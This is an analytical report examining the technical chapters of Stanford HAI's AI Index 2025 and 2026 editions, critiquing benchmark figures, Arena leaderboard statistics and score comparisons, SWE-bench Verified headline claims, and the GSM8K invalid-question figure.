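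The 2025 AI Index states in its highlights that AI systems solved only 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. That was the best result when the benchmark came out. Later in the same chapter, the report gives a score of 25.2% for o3, citing OpenAI. Readers of the highlights alone would have missed this more than tenfold increase.

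### Was AI progress accelerating in 2026?

The first takeaway of the 2026 edition is "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating and reaching more people than ever." In support, Stanford HAI cites tests on which AI had reached human baselines, a large rise in SWE-bench Verified scores, and AI's spread to 88% of organisations, which measures adoption rather than capability.

The technical chapter has more direct evidence:

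| Benchmark | Task | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | Under 10% (2024) | 38.3% (2025) |
| OSWorld | Using a computer's programs | About 12% (2024) | 66.3% (2025) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Technical work with typed commands | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% (early 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | Near 0% (2024) | 31.3% (end of 2025) |
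| MLE-bench | Machine learning competitions | About 17% (2024) | 64.4% (early 2026) |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity exercises | 15% (2024) | 93% (early 2026) |

These large gains on varied, demanding tasks are strong evidence against a plateau. The 31.3% on FrontierMath is not comparable with o3's earlier 25.2%, because the newer score covers only the hardest problems.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, is another example. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computation. In 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. These changes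 in working conditions are more impressive than the one additional problem solved.

The gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on IMO-ProofBench, a separate test of olympiad-style proofs, so the medal did not mean that AI had mastered mathematical proof. On the same test, Aletheia scored 91.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 35.7%.

The evidence for acceleration is weaker than the evidence against a plateau. Showing that progress is speeding up requires at least two successive gains, with the later one larger. Most figures in the table have only a starting point and an end point, so they show a single gain. Where the two editions allow a comparison, the yearly gain shrank from 48.9 to 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond and from 18.8 to 10 points on MMMU. Both tests were running out of room for improvement, so these smaller gains do not show a slowdown in AI either.

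Some of the gains also depend on which leaderboard the staff used. The 2026 AI Index reports that accuracy on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, rose about 54 points, from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% in September. But the 2025 edition had already reported a score of 65.1% for 2024, and measured from that score the gain is about 9 points. The newer figures come from a leaderboard at Princeton, which probably includes different systems.

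Scores on a few of the new professional tests have hardly risen, despite large gains elsewhere. On TaxEval, which has more than 1,500 questions about tax, the best model in early 2026 was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 77.1%, compared with 74.5% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. On MortgageTax, which requires models to extract information from tax documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less than 1 point behind the much newer leader. The models may have improved little at this work, or the tests may be poor at detecting improvement.

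### Clocks and household robots

The AI Index contrasts the olympiad medal with reading analog clocks, a task that most people find easy. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 analog clocks. People got 90.1% of the correctly formatted clocks right, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got about 50%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

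In one study, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar designs but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials and thinner hands. Models that confused the hour hand with the minute hand also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was combining several visual clues in one picture, not a lack of training data.

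The contrast with mathematics is striking, but the staff compared two different systems. Gemini Deep Think won the medal, and GPT-5.4 led on clocks. Clock reading was also improving quickly. GPT-5.2 had scored only 15% on ClockBench, less than a third of GPT-5.4's result.

The other AI weakness listed in the takeaways is household work. The claim that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" is misleading because the figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a computer simulation of 1,000 chores in virtual homes. The chores were chosen by asking people what they wanted robots to do. In a 2025 competition, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit for finished steps.

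Stanford HAI contrasts this with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, and attributes the gap to homes being less predictable than laboratories. But RLBench is a simulation too. Its 18 tasks are short, such as picking up or stacking objects, and a system can learn from 100 demonstrations of each. The chores in BEHAVIOR-1K take many steps and require the robot to move around. The two scores show that long tasks are much harder than short ones, but they don't measure how a physical robot would perform in a home.

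Driverless taxis provided better evidence of what AI could do in the physical world, because they carried real passengers. The American company Waymo provided about 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024, according to the 2025 edition, and about 450,000 trips a week in late 2025, according to the 2026 edition. It operated mainly in places with good weather, and remote staff could take over when necessary.

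### Why did measurement become a main finding?

*The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) had already said that computer vision researchers needed to agree on harder tests. The 2025 chapter also discussed faulty benchmarks at length. It cited a review of 24 prominent benchmarks, of which 14 did not report statistical significance and 17 did not provide the code needed to reproduce the results. But that edition's highlights omitted these problems and presented harder tests as the answer to saturation.

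The 2026 chapter opens with the highlight that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks. Some benchmarks became saturated within months, though their creators had expected them to last for years. Another highlight covers invalid test questions and companies that adapt their models to a leaderboard. In the report's introduction, the staff wrote that measurements of AI were "increasingly difficult to rely on".

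Several changes help explain the new tone. Leading models performed so similarly that small errors in a test could change their ranking. Companies were also disclosing less about how they built their models. Lynch reports that the average score on an index measuring this disclosure fell from 58 to 40 points in a year. And AI was moving into work that is hard to grade, such as helping customers while following a company's rules.

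A single score can also mix several abilities. In one study, researchers separated how well models understand long documents from what the models already knew. A model that had ranked seventh by its ordinary score then came first.

The doubts about measurement weaken the claim that progress is accelerating. Contamination can make progress look larger than it is, but saturation and wrong answer keys can hide it. The staff did not try to estimate the combined effect. They also left benchmark reliability out of the report's 15 main takeaways, the first of which is about acceleration. As a result, that list gives a more confident account than the technical chapter.

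The staff suggested that researchers could improve tests by running them like supervised exams, with secure conditions, regularly replaced questions and a delay before publishing results. Researchers could also test people and AI working together, because many real users supervise and correct the system. Testing them together would change what the AI Index measures, since its main chart only compares AI performance with human performance.

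### The six editions side by side

The table shows the main conclusion of each technical chapter since 2021, as stated in the chapter or in the report's takeaways about it, along with the main evidence and the staff's main reservation.

| Edition | Main conclusion | Main evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI can generate convincing text, audio and images, and language systems are outrunning their tests | 90.3 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people | Output is convincing only in some uses, and harder tests are needed |
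| 2022 | The best systems use extra training data, and AI leads people on basic reading | Extra data in 9 of 10 top systems; AI 1% to 5% ahead on SuperGLUE and SQuAD | AI has not mastered complex language tasks |
| 2023 | Yearly gains on many benchmarks are marginal | Median gain of 4% across 23 benchmarks | Benchmarks are becoming saturated faster |
| 2024 | AI beats people on some tasks, but not on all | AI ahead on seven of the nine benchmarks in the main chart | AI is far behind on newer tests, such as GPQA |
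| 2025 | AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever | One-year gains of 18.8 points on MMMU and 48.9 on GPQA Diamond | Complex reasoning and planning are unreliable |
| 2026 | AI capability is accelerating | OSWorld from about 12% to 66.3%; Humanity's Last Exam from under 10% to 38.3% | Benchmarks are failing to keep up, and abilities are uneven |

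## How does the Index measure the gap between leading models?

The AI Index compares leading models mainly by Arena scores, which are based on people's votes. The leaders' scores were very close in March 2026. The rating formula predicts that voters would prefer Anthropic's best model to the best model from fourth-placed OpenAI only about 53% of the time. However, the Index gives many gaps as percentages, which have no fixed meaning for Arena scores, and its most striking evidence of convergence comes from comparing two different versions of the leaderboard. Models that are close in the voting can also differ greatly on difficult tasks.

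### From votes to scores

Voters on Arena choose the better of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. Its text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating skill from contests between pairs, which is also common in sports. The method gives each AI model a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the higher-scoring model should win:

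expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

When two models have equal scores, each is expected to win 50% of their matchups, and a model that leads by 400 points is expected to win 91%. Software finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes.

Two models' scores can be compared even if voters never compared the models directly, as long as a chain of votes connects them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena, that this depends on two assumptions. If voters prefer model A to model B and model B to model C, they must also prefer A to C. The votes must also be a fair sample of how each model performs.

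The table converts the main gaps in this section into expected win rates, leaving ties aside.

| Gap in points | Comparison | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | Best closed-weight over best open-weight model, May 2023 | 73% |
| 97 | First over fourth company, February 2025 | 64% |
| 49 | Best closed-weight over best open-weight model, March 2026 | 57% |
| 39 | Best American over best Chinese model, March 2026 | 56% |
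| 22 | First over fourth company, March 2026 | 53% |
| 7 | Best closed-weight over best open-weight model, August 2024 | 51% |

Every score has a margin of error, so a small gap may not be real. Arena now shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could have within these margins. Stanford HAI notes in the 2026 edition that the margins overlap for many of the top fifteen models. The chapter also gives the leader's score as 1,503 in the comparison of companies and about 1,510 in the section on language, a difference almost as large as Anthropic's 9-point lead over Google.

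### Why "2.7%" has no fixed meaning

In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI gives the gap as 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

As with chess ratings, the 39-point difference is meaningful, but the level of the scores is arbitrary. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site sets the level by "anchoring", or fixing one model at a chosen score and calculating the others relative to it. In that analysis, the anchor is Mixtral-8x7B, an older open-weight model, at 1,114 points. If the site had chosen 114 instead, every score would be 1,000 points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 would have 503 points and Dola-Seed 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%. The votes and the expected win rate of 56% would stay the same.

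The percentages also shrink as scores rise. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, by 174 points, or 15.2%. The same 174-point lead over GLM-5, the best open-weight model of March 2026, would be only 12.0%. Readers who follow the percentages would therefore see some convergence even if voters' preferences had not changed.

The choice of base also explains a small inconsistency in the 2026 edition, which gives the lead of closed-weight models as 3.4% in the text and 3.3% in the highlights. The 49-point gap is 3.4% of the lower score and 3.3% of the higher one.

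Stanford HAI adds that the gap between the United States and China stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. A single-digit percentage gap can still be large. A model 9% ahead of one with 1,464 points would lead by 132 points and win about 68% of the time.

### What gaps did the editions report?

| Comparison | 2023 or January 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and tenth model | 11.9% | 5.4% | Not given |
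| First and second model | 4.9% | 0.7% | Not given |
| Best closed-weight and best open-weight model | 8.0% | 1.7% (23 points) | 3.4% (49 points) |
| Best American and best Chinese model | 9.3% | 1.7% (23 points) | 2.7% (39 points) |
| First and fourth company | Not given | 97 points | 22 points |

The 2024 edition put the gap between the first and tenth models at 11.9%. If the tenth model had about 1,100 points, the gap was about 130 points and the leader would beat it 68% of the time. By early 2025 the gap was 5.4%, or about 71 points given the top score of 1,385, which implies a win rate of 60%. The 2026 edition did not update this figure, but it reported that the top fifteen models spanned about 46 points, so the first and tenth were closer than that.

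The top of the ranking can also become more crowded without any company catching up, because companies enter several versions of their models. The fifteen leading models of early 2026 came from five companies, with five of them from Anthropic. By 22 November 2026, the top fifteen came from three companies, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The first and tenth models were 26 points apart, but the best model from any other company was at least 34 points behind the leader.

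The 2025 edition reported that the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models had nearly disappeared. On MMLU, the gap fell from 15.9 percentage points in late 2023 to 0.1 a year later. Stanford HAI attributed the narrowing largely to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to later models such as DeepSeek-V3. The 2026 edition reported that the gap had reopened. On Arena, it grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026.

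The 2026 edition's figures suggest that the gap between open and closed models reached its low point later than August 2024. In the edition's comparison of countries, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model in February 2025, so the gap between open and closed models was at most 5 points that month. Open-weight models had therefore almost caught up twice and fallen behind again each time.

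The highlights also say that six of the top ten models on Arena are closed-weight. This conflicts with the chapter's list of the top fifteen, which does not include GLM-5, the best open-weight model. If that list is correct, all of the top ten were closed-weight.

**The United States and China.** The 2025 edition supported its finding with four benchmarks as well as votes. The table shows the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, in percentage points.

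| Benchmark | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Chinese models had improved a great deal, but more than half of the American lead on MMMU remained. MMLU, MATH and HumanEval were close to saturation, which narrows the gaps between the leading models' scores.

The 2026 edition compares the leading models using only Arena scores. Its highlights say the gap "has effectively closed", which is reasonable if it means that voters prefer the American model only 56% of the time. But in the Index's own data, the American lead grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 points over the following year.

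### Did the top four companies converge?

In the 2026 edition's strongest evidence of convergence, the gap between the first and fourth of the top four models fell from roughly 97 points in the previous edition to fewer than 25 in March 2026. Each of the four is its company's best model.

| Place | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google, 1,385 | Anthropic, 1,503 |
| 2 | OpenAI, 1,366 | xAI, 1,495 |
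| 3 | DeepSeek, 1,362 | Google, 1,494 |
| 4 | xAI, 1,288 | OpenAI, 1,481 |
| Gap between first and third | 23 points | 9 points |
| Gap between first and fourth | 97 points | 22 points |

Most of the 97-point gap came from xAI, which was 74 points behind the third company, while the top three were already within 23 points of each other. These figures date from mid-February 2025. On 4 March, according to Singh and colleagues, xAI's new Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both reached the top of the leaderboard. DeepSeek was then probably in fourth place, much closer to the leader than xAI had been. Much of the convergence that the 2026 edition describes over a year may therefore have happened in a few weeks.

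The two editions also used different versions of the leaderboard. For February 2025, the 2025 edition has Google leading with 1,385 points and DeepSeek at 1,362, while the 2026 edition has OpenAI leading with 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400.

A different anchor cannot explain this, because it would add the same number of points to every model's score and leave DeepSeek 23 points behind Google. In the newer data, DeepSeek gained 38 points, while Google gained at most 20, since no American model scored above 1,405.

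The most likely cause is style control. People may prefer an answer because it is longer or neatly formatted, even if its content is no better. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and list items. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, according to Arena.

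The charts in the 2026 edition use scores with style control. The 2025 edition does not mention style control, and the adjusted ranking was still separate from the main one at the time. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena table from 25 June 2025, shows the adjusted ranking in its own column. The 2025 edition's scores are therefore probably unadjusted, though new votes during February may also have changed them.

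Readers cannot recalculate the 97-point gap from the 2026 edition, because it includes only two scores for February 2025, for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. A rough check suggests that the gap would be smaller with style control. In the 2025 edition, xAI's best model was 4 points ahead of Anthropic's. In Arena's ranking from November 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 204th and Grok 2 is 250th, so Anthropic would probably have taken fourth place from xAI, with a score closer to the leader's.

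Arena has since published the full history of its leaderboards, both with and without style control, so the staff could use it to settle the question. For a fair comparison, they would only need to take each company's best score in February 2025 and March 2026 from the same version.

Later and intermediate figures suggest the gap rises and falls as companies release new models. Cherry AI's copy from June 2025 shows Google at 1,477, OpenAI at 1,428, DeepSeek at 1,424 and xAI at 1,422, a span of 55 points. In November 2026 the span was at least 34 points, compared with 22 in March. These figures don't all come from the same version, but they give little support for a steady trend towards zero.

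### How much can companies influence their scores?

Singh and colleagues argued in April 2025 that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. They analyzed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, collected between January 2024 and April 2025. They disclosed in the paper that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Developers could enter unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one did and release only the best. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

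Choosing the best of several scores creates a bias even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on which people happen to vote and what they ask, so the highest score tends to come from a lucky version and overstate how good that version is.

To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

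Arena replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct but does not answer the objection, because a company can exploit noise by testing many versions. With margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical versions would be expected to score about 20 points too high. That is nearly as large as the 22-point gap between the top four companies in 2026.

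Arena's stronger argument is that the advantage fades. People keep voting after a model's release, and luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones. Arena estimated that a company would gain about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that the gain would approach zero as more votes came in. It also objected to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that showed much larger gains, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Singh and colleagues also report the simulation's results inconsistently. Their paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but a later passage gives about 50 points from 20.

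The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Developers can learn from the requests and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer could test models privately if the site had capacity.

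One of Arena's corrections mostly reflects a difference in how the two sources counted open models. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not 8.8%. The paper counted open-weight models (29.7% of the data) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%), and the two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test whether the data helped, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests the model had adapted to Arena's kind of question more than it had improved in general. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that developers can train for such questions, but not how many points they would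 gain on Arena itself.

Meta's Llama 4 was an example of a model made to win votes. In April 2025, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported that Meta's best score had hardly changed since early 2025 and stood at 1,335, 168 points behind Anthropic. By November 2026, however, Meta's Muse Wonder was level with the third-ranked model at 1,512.

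Arena has changed several rules since the dispute. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough votes came in after release. Arena had already started giving less weight to models that appear very often. These changes address some of the criticism, but developers can still test several versions and choose which to release.

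Ordinary changes to the website can also affect models' scores. In 2025, Arena began letting people continue a conversation with two new models after each vote. LMArena found that counting these later votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better when the earlier answers in the conversation came from other Gemini models. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for a similar advantage in another type of contest, and for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left.

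When the leading companies are only 8 or 9 points apart, the voting format, the adjustment for style and the luck of early votes can decide which is first, but these factors don't make a 174-point gap doubtful.

### How far behind are open-weight models in months?

Some researchers instead measure a gap by how long ago the best closed-weight models reached the current level of the best open-weight model. This lag is easier to interpret than a difference in Arena points, and it does not depend on where the scale starts.

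Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed-weight models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. China therefore led the United States by about three months in open-weight models, although the AI Index charted an American lead for models overall.

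The two estimates differ partly because Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity, while Raschka used a broader set of tests. Timing may also have mattered, because Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared on an Arena leaderboard. A gap measured in months grows while open-weight developers release nothing and can shrink suddenly when they release a strong model.

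Gaps in Arena scores convert roughly into months of progress. In the 2026 edition's data, the top score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 49-point lead of closed-weight models equaled about six and a half months of progress, the American lead over China about five, and the gap between the first and fourth companies about three.

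How many months a score gap represents depends heavily on how fast the top score is rising. Between March and November 2026, the top score rose by only 24 points, to 1,527, or about 3 points a month. The scale itself seems not to have shifted, since Claude Opus 4.6 still had 1,503 points in November. At this slower pace, a 49-point gap would equal about 16 months of progress.

### When do close votes hide a large gap?

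Two models can be nearly tied in the votes but far apart on hard tasks if few requests are hard. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level requests, which made up 5.5% of the total, and reported that these requests separated models more sharply.

For example, suppose one model wins 80% of the votes on expert-level requests and the two models tie on everything else. The better model would win only 51.7% of all votes, a gap of about 11 points, but the gap on expert-level requests alone would be about 240 points. That difference would matter to a research chemist, even though someone who mostly wants help with emails could reasonably treat the two models as equal.

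Voters also have to recognise the better answer, which is harder on difficult tasks. Even an expert may not want to spend an hour checking a long proof before voting. Style control removes some of the effect of formatting, but it does not help voters judge which proof is correct.

Task length also matters. Most votes on the text leaderboard follow a short exchange, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can work on a software project for several hours. In the 2026 edition, the top fifteen models were within about 4 percentage points of each other on MMLU-Pro, but the top fifteen on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which includes tasks with several steps, were spread over 21 points. The two charts include different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

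The newest models are a clearer example. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Arena's text leaderboard that month, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points, 1 fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GPT-6 Astra was not in the top fifteen, although Arena had been ranking it since September.

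## Do the headline figures match their sources?

Most readers would misunderstand two widely quoted figures from the 2026 edition. The rise "from 60% to near 100%" on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, is measured as a percentage of a human baseline that the technical chapter does not state. In the chapter's chart of models tested under the same setup, the best raw score is 76.8%. The "error rates up to 42%" on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, almost certainly come from a misread chart. In the original, 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty.

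### What does "near 100%" on SWE-bench Verified mean?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench, taken from 12 open-source software projects. For each one, an AI system has to write a patch, a change to the project's code that fixes the problem. The system gets credit only if the patched code passes automated tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after programmers had screened out problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

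Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 edition's first takeaway that AI systems went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline within a year. The technical chapter repeats the two numbers without mentioning the baseline in the same sentence, although the surrounding paragraph discusses the chart comparing AI with human performance. The press then omitted the baseline altogether. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports a rise "from 60% to near 100% in just one year", and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) describes the same jump. Readers of either article would conclude that AI now fixes nearly every problem in the test.

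The editions contain several different kinds of figure for this benchmark:

| Where | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 edition | 4.8% | Raw score of Claude 2 on the full SWE-bench, when told which files to change |
| 2025 edition | 4.4% for 2023, 71.7% for 2024 | Best raw scores |
| 2026 edition, chart against human performance | About 60% for 2024, close to 100% for 2025 | Share of an unstated human baseline |
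| 2026 edition, timeline of new models | 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 76.3% for GPT-5.1, at least 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Raw scores, with no common test setup given |
| 2026 edition, section on SWE-bench | 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 | Best raw score in February 2026 under one common test setup |

The 76.8% figure is the most useful of these for comparing models, because every model in that chart used the same agent software. It also means that "near 100%" cannot be a raw score. If the staff got almost 100% by dividing a score of about 77% by the human baseline, the baseline must have been only slightly higher, perhaps 77% to 80%.

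It is unclear which people would score 77% to 80%. Every problem in the test comes with a human-written patch that the project accepted and that passes the automated tests. By that standard people score 100%, and the best AI system in the common setup is at 76.8% of the human baseline. A lower baseline could come from programmers who had limited time or did not know the project, but the chapter describes no such group. The missing number may be in the public Google Drive folder where Stanford HAI shares the raw data behind its charts.

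### Why doesn't the 2024 figure match the previous edition?

The starting point of 60% is harder to explain than the end point. The 2025 edition gave 71.7% as the best score for 2024, from OpenAI's o3. A human baseline can't exceed 100%, so dividing by it can't bring this score below 71.7%. The staff must have used a different AI score for 2024, unless the 60% is a mistake.

They probably left out o3. With a baseline of about 78%, a relative score of 60% corresponds to a raw score of about 47%. This fits a remark by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, that the best models of early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the problems. OpenAI announced o3's result in December 2024 but didn't release the model until April 2025, which is a reason to exclude it.

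Stanford HAI does not apply that rule consistently in the 2026 chapter. In the GPQA Diamond section, it still credits o3 with passing the expert baseline in late 2024, using a score from the same OpenAI announcement.

Using o3's score for 2024, with the same assumed baseline of 78%, would put AI at about 92% of the human level that year. The rise to "near 100%" would then be roughly 8 points instead of 40. The best raw score rose by 67.3 points from 2023 to 2024, but by only about 5 points from 2024 to 2025 if 76.8% is the 2025 figure. These scores come from different setups, so they do not prove that progress slowed, but they also don't support the chapter's statement that the pace of improvement on this test "is rapidly accelerating".

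### Would the projects accept the patches?

A software project might turn down a patch that passes the automated tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches from five AI models without being told whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated grader had passed 265 of the patches.

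Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although they judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable one. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

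Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, which is a more serious failing in a test of whether AI can fix problems.

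METR made several choices that favoured the models. It removed leftover debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers not to expect new tests, which a project would normally require. But the models were at a disadvantage because they had only one try, while a human programmer usually gets comments on a first attempt and revises it. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

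The reference rate of 68% is the least certain number in the study. It is based on only 47 human patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. The adjusted scores could be noticeably higher or lower, but the finding does not depend on the adjustment, because the maintainers and the grader differ by 35 points without it.

METR also tested whether the gap is growing, and found that the models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their scores from the grader. This result is weak because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that led the field at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Verified overstates how much finished work AI agents can do, but poor evidence about how fast they are improving.

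If the average gap of 24 points still held for Claude Opus 4.5, its 76.8% would correspond to about 53% of the human reference. This estimate is rough because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and METR noted that its results might not apply to later ones. Most of the problems are also small. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, so neither the tests nor the maintainers' verdicts are strong evidence about larger projects.

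### What did OpenAI find wrong with the test?

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had released less than two years earlier. Its researchers had audited 138 problems that o3 could not solve reliably, and judged that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that could reject a working patch. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

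The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 may have faults too, but OpenAI selected the 138 where faults were most likely. Because of these faults, a system that doesn't cheat could stop improving well below 100%, which would make the remaining differences between leading models hard to interpret.

METR's results seem to contradict this, but METR and OpenAI examined different things. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject a patch that failed the automated grader, and checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27. METR was asking whether a given AI patch deserved to pass, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a good patch. A test can be unfair even if the patch it rejects is bad. METR's sample was also small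 and did not focus on the hardest problems.

OpenAI also found signs of contamination. For some tasks, the leading models it examined, including its own and competitors', could reproduce the original human patch or specific details of the problem description. SWE-bench Verified is particularly at risk because its problems and solutions were on public websites long before the benchmark existed, so a company that collects code from the web can easily train on them unintentionally.

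Faulty tests push scores down and contamination pushes them up, and OpenAI's audit does not establish which effect is larger. OpenAI competes with the other companies on this benchmark, so it had an interest in how people judged the results. Even so, it was criticising a test it had helped create, and other programmers can check the faults it described. The 2026 edition's section on SWE-bench mentions neither the audit nor METR's study, both of which came out shortly before it.

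### Are 42% of GSM8K's questions invalid?

The second figure also involves a selected group of questions. The 2026 chapter reports in its highlights that a review found rates of invalid questions "ranging from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the review in question, tested a method for finding invalid questions quickly and was not meant to measure how many each benchmark contains.

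The method uses many AI models' right and wrong answers, in this case from 90 models on 997 GSM8K questions. If a question is sound, models that do well on the rest of the test should tend to get it right. When strong models fail a question that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. For each question, the researchers averaged the correlations between its results and those of every other question. They then gave the 50 questions with the most suspicious results to an expert, who decided which were invalid.

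Truong and colleagues summarise the outcome for each benchmark as "Precision@50":

Precision@50 = invalid questions the expert confirmed among the 50 ÷ 50

This is the label on the vertical axis of the AI Index's chart. It refers to the share of bad questions among those the method ranks as most suspect, so a high value means that the method is good at picking out bad questions, not that the whole benchmark has a high error rate. In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues explained that they chose this measure because it focuses on the top-ranked questions instead of the entire dataset.

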